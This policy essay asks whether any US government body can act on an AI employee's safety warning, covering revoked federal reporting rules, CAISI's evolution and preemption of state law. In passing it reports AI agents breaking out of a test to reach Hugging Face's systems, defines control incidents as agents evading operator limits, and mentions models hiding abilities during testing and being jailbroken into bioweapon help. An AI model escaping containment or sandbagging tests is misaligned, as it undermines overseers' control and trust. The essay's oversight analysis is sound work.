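# Whether any US government body has the mandate to act on an AI insider's warning: federal deregulation and the preemption of state law

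## What a government needs in order to act on an insider's warning

The United States has no single agency that regulates artificial intelligence. The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, mostly test those models for danger themselves, and often only their own staff know the results. An insider report is information about a danger or wrongdoing at an AI developer that a current or former employee or contractor gives to an outside authority. Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that employees are much better placed than a regulator to notice such dangers, because AI changes fast and few people outside the companies understand it.

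Much of the debate about insiders' warnings concerns whether a company may fire the insider, sue her or take back her shares, and less concerns the official who receives the warning. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has loosened federal AI policy and tried to override state AI laws, so it is no longer obvious which official that would be or what that official could do next.

### The four requirements

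To act on an insider's warning, a public body needs a way to receive it, legal authority over the developer, staff who can judge the claim, and a political mandate to use that authority.

A government needs a way to receive insiders' warnings. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, existing whistleblower protections tend to apply only when the subject qualifies and the worker has followed the established reporting protocol. Where no protocol exists, a worker has to guess how to report. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on an earlier draft of the California report, the legal research organisation LawAI proposes a designated government hotline or office. This would assure companies that officials were handling their secrets securely and give insiders more reason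 to think that someone would use their information. Ganz and Koch would add deadlines like those in the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, which gives an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to send substantive feedback.

Legal authority is a power, given by statute, to investigate, compel or penalise. The extent of that power matters a great deal when a warning concerns an unreleased model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework built around a mandatory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if the test was still unfinished at a set deadline. An office with those powers could agree with an insider's warning and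 still be unable to stop the release.

Staffing is the requirement that legislators can most easily forget, since a statute can create an office without filling it. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI disclosures to have its own technical experts or ready access to some. The agency also needs enough staff to handle the tips it receives. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2024. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, cite critics who put the staff sifting those tips at 30 to 50 people, or roughly 500 or more tips per person each year. An AI office would have far fewer companies to watch (the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs), though each tip might take much longer to check.

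A political mandate is instruction or backing from elected leaders to use a legal authority for a given purpose. No whistleblower statute can supply it. Without one, harm may be done before any report arrives, because people who expect nothing to happen have less reason to come forward. Beri and Baker looked for this effect in thirty well-known whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020. Doubt that anyone would act on the tip clearly weighed against reporting in twelve cases and clearly did not in five. The record was too thin to tell in the other thirteen, so they put the share between 40 and 83 per cent. The sample is small. It also leaves out anyone whom the same doubt kept silent, so the real deterrent could well be stronger.

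These requirements deliberately leave out anti-retaliation protection, the legal remedy for workers whose employers punish them for reporting. This protection makes reports more likely, but it does not require anyone to act on them.

### Authority without a mandate, and the reverse

In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) recounts the sequence to show how easily one president can undo another's orders. The sequence also shows the difference between having the authority to act and having a mandate to do so. Each change came from a new president, without a new statute. An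 official who dealt with contractors in 1995 worked under much the same law as in 1992 but had no instruction to require the notices.

Guantánamo Bay is an example of a clear mandate without the funding to carry it out. In his first week in office, Obama issued an order that his administration presented as the first step towards closing the detention facility there. But Congress, which controls federal money, barred spending on moving the detainees to the United States. The facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service described the episode in July 2024.

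Congress can also stop an agency from using a power that the agency still legally has. For example, it may forbid the agency to spend appropriated funds on enforcing a rule that is already final, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). A whistleblower usually can't sue to make an agency act, either. Federal law allows suits over most final agency decisions, but not over those that a statute leaves to the agency's discretion, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have presumed that a refusal to enforce belongs in that category.

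### Statutes, rules, orders and preemption

How long a power lasts depends on the kind of law that created it. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency can write rules under a power delegated by statute, and a valid rule binds companies as a statute does. To issue or repeal a rule, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them. A White House office also reviews significant rules for consistency with the president's preferences. An executive order is quicker than a statute or a rule. The president signs it, and it usually directs the rest of the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) points out that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, and that their legal effect depends on the legal authority behind them. A president can therefore order an agency to use or not use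 a power it already has, but cannot give it a power over private companies that neither Congress nor the Constitution has provided.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override contrary state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into express and implied forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when courts infer it from a federal law's structure and purpose. Courts may infer it because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety, or because state and federal law conflict. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In every form, the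 test is what Congress intended. Judges sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly.

How much state law a federal statute preempts depends on how it is written. Suppose a state requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and Congress then sets a national deadline of 30. The state deadline stands if the federal law is a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, but falls if it is a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more. Many federal statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws they do not displace. A state office that has lost the law it enforces may still take an insider's report but can do little about it.

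### An engineer with a test result

In a hypothetical case, an evaluation engineer at a large frontier developer tests models before release. She finds that a new model gives highly effective help with making a biological weapon once a user gets around its safeguards with carefully written prompts. Her managers have seen the results. The release is two weeks away, and she wants to tell the government.

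In version A, the company has published a safety report on the model stating that testing found no such capability. In version B, its safety report describes the tests in general terms and leaves this result out. The company has published nothing false and has not clearly broken any law.

Version A gives officials familiar law to work with, because consumer-protection and securities law already punish some false statements by companies, and an investigator can compare the published report with the test results. The engineer still isn't guaranteed to win. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* includes a similar example about conventional explosives, in which the company also issues false statements about its results. LawAI judged that a worker who reported this would probably not have been protected under the then-current version of the bill that became SB 53, California's 2025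 frontier AI law, because it covered only very large harms that came about in one of four listed ways.

Version B is harder at nearly every step, beginning with the engineer's position. California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI considers the most important existing protection for frontier AI staff, covers reports of a violation of some law or regulation, and she has no violation to report. Her test results may well be a trade secret. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. She has probably signed a nondisclosure agreement too. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described this problem in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary protections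 "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Some laws reach further. Illinois protects a worker who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. The federal statute for government employees uses a similar standard. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) want Congress to extend that standard to AI companies. They cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. SB 53 as enacted protects safety disclosures only about catastrophic risks,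 with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The engineer's bioweapon result might meet that threshold, but a model that helped with smaller attacks would not.

Even if the engineer is fully protected, the official who receives her report in version B may have no law to enforce. A good investigator could confirm every number in her file and still lack grounds for a subpoena, a fine or an order to delay the release. Version B also demands more of the agency's staff, who have to judge for themselves whether the capability is dangerous enough to matter, since they cannot settle the question by finding a contradiction between two documents. They would probably have to do this over the objections of the company's own experts and with the release date approaching.

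### The argument that no body is left

The pessimistic view of the American position can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Acting on an insider report takes a body that has a way to receive it, legal authority over the developer, staff able to judge the claim, and a political mandate.
2. Federal policy since January 2025 has removed or redirected every federal body of that kind.
3. Preemption removes, or will remove, the state bodies.
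4. So no such body is left.

Few people openly dispute premise 1, but they disagree about how much authority is enough. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. An agency that can only fine a company after deployment does not meet that standard. One could also object that a warning sometimes works without a public body. Sayidali and colleagues recall that OpenAI backed down over its lifelong non-disparagement agreements after press coverage, when the law offered its departing researcher Daniel Kokotajlo little help. But that dispute was about a contract, and it is harder to get a company to hold back a finished model through bad publicity.

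Premise 2 depends on the word "every". The administration set up new AI task forces in the autumn of 2026, and its defenders can argue that these replace what it removed. Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, can point instead to congressional committees. Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee leaders who promise to investigate AI companies. A committee can compel testimony and documents but cannot order a developer to postpone a release, so whether it counts as a body of the required kind depends on how premise 1 defines authority.

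Premise 3 is the most openly contested, partly because it combines a claim about the present with a prediction. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes the claim about the present, denying that the president or a federal agency acting alone can displace state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Whether the prediction comes true depends on what Congress writes. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill to regulate frontier developers, so that it would preempt only weaker state laws. The technology industry would prefer one standard for all fifty states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States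 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the trade group leader Matt Schruers argued for a single standard at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that even a three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI".

Fiefia's 2026 bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a Utah state office within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). No federal law had preempted it, so Premise 3 could be wrong about the legal mechanism and still be nearly right about the outcome for states.

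The conclusion follows if the three premises hold, but it is so broad that a single surviving body would refute it. It may also be true in only one version of the engineer's case. An agency that has power over false statements, and leaders willing to use that power, would give her somewhere to take her warning in version A but might not be able to help her in version B.

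## The revoked federal safety order and what it had required

For a short time, federal officials had a legal right to see the kind of result the engineer wants to report. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order covered many subjects, including visas for AI researchers and labels for synthetic images. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the largest models.

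### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses, so the engineer's company could not have argued that its safeguards exempted the new model.

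The order used computing power as a stand-in for a model's dangers, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion trillion. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

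Developers had to tell the government about three things:

- their current and planned training runs, including how they protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

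The duty to report test results would have covered the engineer's finding. The tests would eventually follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that housed the new AI Safety Institute. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events. But section 4.2 did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had not tested for a dangerous ability had no result to report.

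### The Defense Production Act

Biden's order relied for its statutory authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that American industry could supply the military. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where this helps to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

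The statute's purpose shaped how BIS justified the reports. In its proposed reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, September 2024), BIS argued that makers of military equipment already used AI and that unreliable models could cause accidents in defence work. It also wanted to know which models hostile states or terrorists might turn into weapons. These concerns are reasonable, but they are about preparing the defence industry and do not easily justify general safety regulation. A developer that didn't want to report could have challenged the order on that ground. Section 705 also covers only gathering information, and does not let an official order a company to hold back a model.

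### From a survey to a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that developers would begin giving the government their safety test results.

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. The September 2024 proposal laid out a quarterly cycle. By the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying cluster, that it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects in the order, and could add others about safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix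 an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

BIS also adjusted the thresholds by dropping the condition that a cluster sit in a single data centre and requiring faster networking between the machines. It left biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich, and that the new survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is around 330 hours each, which is not much for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

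The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished, based on a copy from that November. The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to the regulations on industrial surveys, but the legal database Counsel Stack's *Industrial Base Surveys* lists no section in that part of the code after 702.6. The quarterly duty therefore never took effect, and in practice the companies' obligation was to answer the January 2024 survey.

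### Revocation, review and the Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. According to Counsel Stack, he did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders, with the safety order as the 59th item.

Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have done under it. Three days after the revocation, in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump instructed his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser to review immediately all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under the old order. As far as the law allowed, agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The proposed reporting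 rule was within the scope of this review.

The same order called for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan directed the White House science office to ask businesses and the public which federal rules held AI back. It directed the Office of Management and Budget, which also reviews significant new rules, to work with every agency to find rules, guidance and agreements that unnecessarily hindered AI development or use, and then revise or repeal them. The plan also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission cases from the Biden years, and for agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding.

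None of this repealed a statute or a final rule, but it made a new reporting duty much harder to propose. A Commerce official who wanted to revive the quarterly reports would have had to get them past a budget office that was looking for AI rules to remove.

### What survived

The revocation left in place section 705 of the Defense Production Act and the survey regulations, including their requirement to comply and penalties for refusing. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites both the statute and the regulations as the legal basis for another of its mandatory surveys. In terms of the four requirements, the president withdrew a mandate but left the underlying legal authority intact, much as successive presidents did with the notices to federal contractors.

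Congress passes most of the Defense Production Act, including the section 705 authority, for a fixed period, and its 2018 renewal ran only until 30 September 2025. A new survey of AI developers would depend on a later extension.

The answers to the 2024 survey also survive, but they are nearly three years old and describe models that the companies have since replaced. Section 705 bars officials from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. The most durable part of the order may be its threshold of 10^26 operations, which California's legislators also used to define a frontier model in SB 53.

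### The engineer's case under the old order

If Biden's order were still in force and BIS had finalised its rule, the engineer's company would have to answer BIS's questions about its red-team tests, including those on biological weapons.

In version A, the company has published a safety report that denies the dangerous result. If it told BIS the truth, the government would already hold a confidential document that contradicted the public one, and the engineer's warning would mainly prompt officials to compare the two. If it gave BIS the same false account, the engineer's test results would be evidence against it. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, and wilfully failing to comply with a section 705 demand can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

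The old order would make a bigger difference in version B, in which the company has legally left the result out of its public report. Under the order, leaving the result out of an answer to BIS would be illegal, so the engineer would have a violation of law to report, which California's whistleblower statute and the federal trade-secret immunity require. If the company had reported the result in full, she would have no violation to report, but BIS would already know about the danger.

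The timetable is a serious weakness. Suppose the company sends its April notification and answers BIS's questions in May. The engineer finds the dangerous capability on 10 June, and the release is set for 24 June. The next notification is not due until 15 July, and the company would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. The finding might not reach the government until mid-August, seven weeks after the release.

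An insider report could have closed that gap. After the engineer's tip, BIS could have asked the company to clarify its May answers, and the company would have had seven days to reply unless it obtained an extension. BIS could then have had the result in writing before the release. It would have needed both the tip, which gave it a reason to ask, and the reporting duty, which had required the May answers.

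The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, saw both problems at the time. Its comments on the proposal, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked BIS for a rule making companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of finding them, and for a confidential channel through which their workers could contact BIS directly. Part of the reasoning was that a company might mislead the government. Chaudhry also expected researchers to disagree honestly about what a result meant, and thought a company would tend to report the interpretation that suited its strategy. This second concern fits the engineer's case well, since her managers have seen the same numbers and are going ahead.

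### Did the revocation remove the power to act?

Although people who think that no federal body is left can cite the revocation as their clearest evidence, there is a good argument that it took away information the government could have used to check an insider's report, but no power to act on one. Section 4.2 gave employees no way to report anything, and the proposed rule provided an email address for companies' notifications but none for their staff. BIS also could not have stopped a release.

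The reply is right about the text of the order, but it understates the loss, because a duty to report also makes concealment illegal. Under a working reporting rule, a company that hid the result in version B would have broken federal law, and prosecutors could have acted on that even though BIS had no say over the release. Part of what was lost had not yet taken effect, since the quarterly rule was still only a proposal in January 2025.

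Supporters of the order could add that the reports were meant as a first step. Biden had also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training and deployment of models that might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including required safety evaluations. It is hard to know what would have come of those recommendations, but a general power to block releases would almost certainly have needed a new statute.

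The claim that the revocation removed a legal power is even weaker. Biden's officials issued a mandatory survey 88 days after he signed the order, without any new law. If section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force, another president could do the same.

### Whether a later measure restored the reports

The closest thing to a replacement is an order Trump signed in June 2026 on reviewing frontier models before release. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before they release it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, and describes the arrangement as early access for national security agencies to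 the most cyber-capable models.

This scheme is better than Biden's order in one respect. Government testers who have the model itself can look for dangers that the company missed or played down, while BIS would have had to rely on the company's own account. If the engineer's employer had joined the scheme, the testers would already have the model two weeks before release, and they could use her warning to choose which prompts to try. But a review focused on hacking might not cover biological weapons. And if the company had declined to take part, it would have broken no rule, and the government would have neither the model nor the company's answers to compare with her file.

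The measures of autumn 2026 did not restore the reporting duty either. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to adopt internal controls and outside audits, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes those commitments as voluntary too. Trump signed an executive order the same day that changed the government's official term for AI. The order "imposes no obligations on private parties", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

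## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Many of the federal employees who test frontier models for danger work in a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Its officials could probably understand the engineer's file better than most people in Washington.

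### The institute under Biden

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the institute's job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a page in a wiki on AI risk, gives its initial budget as $10 million and counts more than 280 organisations in its consortium by December 2024.

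In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not force a developer to sign one. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this kind of testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set national standards. The institute could not set standards that AI developers had to meet.

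Trump's revocation of the safety order took no enforcement power from the institute, because the mandatory reports had gone to the Bureau of Industry and Security. NIST did lose some indirect influence over the companies' red-teaming, which its guidance would have shaped.

### The statement of 3 June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name and mission in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Apart from the institute's old name, the statement does not include the word "safety" and instead uses "security" and "vulnerabilities".

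The testing work continued under CAISI, which would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also help write voluntary standards and work on evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

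Much of CAISI's remaining mission concerned rivalry with other countries. It was to compare American models with those of adversaries, search foreign models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger), track the spread of foreign AI, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It also became the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

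The phrase "demonstrable risks" matters to anyone thinking of reporting a danger. The engineer is well placed because her finding is about biological weapons and she has test results. An employee who suspected that a model was hiding its abilities during tests would have a harder time, because the suspicion is hard to demonstrate and the subject isn't on the list.

CAISI's summary of its work moved further in the same direction in a March 2026 presentation, which listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). A warning that an American model is dangerous to the public could fit under secure deployment, but none of the five explicitly covers it.

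### Agreements and published tests

CAISI has more testing agreements now than it had under Biden. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The new agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release. Developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This lets testers see what a model can do without spending time getting around its refusals.

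The findings of these tests are much harder to learn from public documents. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Both are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. NIST does not publish a comparable list of American models that CAISI tested before release.

By August 2026 Congress was asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in November AP reported that it was still not publishing its research. The halt was either recent or partial, since the GLM-5.2 assessment dates from mid-June at the earliest and CAISI helped write public guidance in October. But a body that publishes assessments of Chinese models and not of American ones provides little public check on American developers.

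CAISI has one indirect form of leverage. NIST lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. Under it, CAISI supports evaluation of AI that agencies may buy. A developer whose model did badly could in principle lose government business, but the result would not stop it from releasing the model to everyone else.

### Money and leadership

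AP puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the wiki's figure for 2024 is right, the allocation has not grown since then, although CAISI now deals with five developers instead of two and models are far more capable. AP calls the division tiny and reports that it has lost staff.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

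Control of CAISI has meanwhile been shifting towards the White House. The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. AP reported in November, citing two former officials, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

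Critics told AP that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others expected the move to bring CAISI more prominence and possibly more money. Both could easily be true for an insider's warning. The engineer's result would reach someone who advises the president more directly, but that person would also have more political reasons to withhold it. The president's instructions to those officials on handling such a finding therefore matter more than CAISI's position within the government.

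### The guidance of October 2026

CAISI's most visible response to the summer's incidents came on 16 October, when it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around its operator's limits. OpenAI's agents did this when they reached Hugging Face's systems from inside a test. Under the practices, developers should restrict what their agents can reach, watch for unexpected activity, keep evidence and be able to shut agents down quickly.

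Work on the guidance began before the summer's incidents. The 2025 Action Plan had asked for it, and NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The incidents may have made the guidance more urgent, but CAISI does not appear to have led any public investigation of them. AP found that CAISI had kept a low profile on safety testing while companies disclosed one cyberattack after another.

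According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the final stage of the guidance says developers should meet their existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. This gives the government a place to receive reports of such incidents in frontier models, which it lacked after Biden's order was revoked. But it depends on companies choosing to send them.

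The engineer's finding wouldn't qualify as a control incident even if her company followed every practice, because the model is following a user's carefully written instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise do not treat the manipulation of agents by hostile prompts as the primary cause of a control incident. A company could adopt all ten practices in good faith and never mention that its new model helps with biological weapons.

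### Whether an employee can report to CAISI

CAISI does not appear to have a channel for insider reports. In late November 2026, its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed only a contact for media inquiries. The mission statement on that page is nearly identical to the 2025 text, except that "SI" replaces "AI", and it still describes CAISI as the industry's point of contact. NIST also has a mailbox for its incident management work, but it is for questions and comments on the programme.

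The engineer is free to write to that mailbox, or to a CAISI scientist she has met at work, but she would have no assurance that the recipient would keep her name from her employer or that anyone would reply before the release. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to look at what AI incident reporting should require. That work could produce a route for employees, though the plans described in the article are about organisations sharing technical evidence with each other.

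### Did the renaming mark a retreat from safety?

In an opinion piece a month after the change, Paulo Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's remarks and the March 2026 focus areas support this view. On this reading, a Commerce Department that treats safety rules as a pretext for censorship is unlikely to welcome AI company employees who bring it evidence of danger.

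The case for continuity rests on what CAISI did after the change. The department could have abandoned the testing of dangerous capabilities by letting its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI lapse, but it kept them on new terms and signed three more. CAISI's 2025 list still included biological and chemical weapons. It left out agents escaping their operators' control, a central worry of the people who had wanted a safety institute, but that risk became the subject of CAISI's longest guidance in 2026, under the heading of security. The institute also had no enforcement powers to lose.

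The record of CAISI's first year or so suggests continuity with the AI Safety Institute. Changing "safety" to "security" harmed CAISI less than its critics feared, and may have helped to keep the testing going under an administration that disliked the older word. The evidence for a retreat is stronger in 2026, when two directors left, regular publication ended and CAISI moved towards the White House. Little of this follows from the new name, because an administration could have done the same to a body still called the AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary can rewrite the body's mission by press release and can also leave the director's post empty.

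On either reading, there is little evidence that the institute ever sought warnings from developers' employees. Under both presidents, its agreements were with companies. Employees may still have lost the expectation that an official would welcome hearing from them, which can matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to report but is very hard to measure.

### Version B at CAISI

The company in version B has legally kept the result out of its safety report. If it also has a testing agreement and has already given CAISI the model, the engineer's tip would help the testers choose their prompts, as it would in the voluntary pre-release review. They may already know from a version without safeguards that the model can help with a biological weapon, but not that a user can get past the safeguards in the version about to go on sale. If they confirmed the result, they could raise it with the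 company, alert the defence and intelligence agencies they work with, or take it to the White House, but they could not order the company to delay the release.

If the company has no agreement with CAISI, or has not given it this model, CAISI has only her file. It could ask for access, but the company could refuse. The request itself would suggest that someone had talked, and probably only a few people have seen the results. Writing to CAISI would also expose her to a trade-secret claim, since in version B she has no violation of law to report.

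CAISI would have its own reasons for caution. It needs developers' consent for each test, and a company that thought the testers were gathering evidence from its employees might share less next time. A regulator with subpoena power depends less on companies' goodwill. CAISI also faces growing competition as a tester. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, whose access they can limit and whose services they can end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked AP what role is left for government testing if companies are encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators.

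Version A, with its false denial, would suit CAISI better. CAISI's scientists could not punish the company, but they could explain the test results to an agency that can.

Some of these weaknesses have proposed remedies. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and bills in Congress would establish it by statute or give the commerce secretary auditors to examine developers. More money would let CAISI hire people to check claims like the engineer's. A statute would make its mission harder to change by announcement, but it would help her in version B only if it also included a way for employees to report and a power to delay a release.

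## Federal agencies that still hold enforcement powers

CAISI could confirm the engineer's result but do very little about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Justice Department probably have few people who can judge a biological-weapons evaluation, but they can demand documents, question executives under oath and take a company to court. Congress wrote most of the laws they enforce long before frontier models existed. Danger alone is rarely illegal, so an insider who goes to one of these agencies usually has to show that the company lied.

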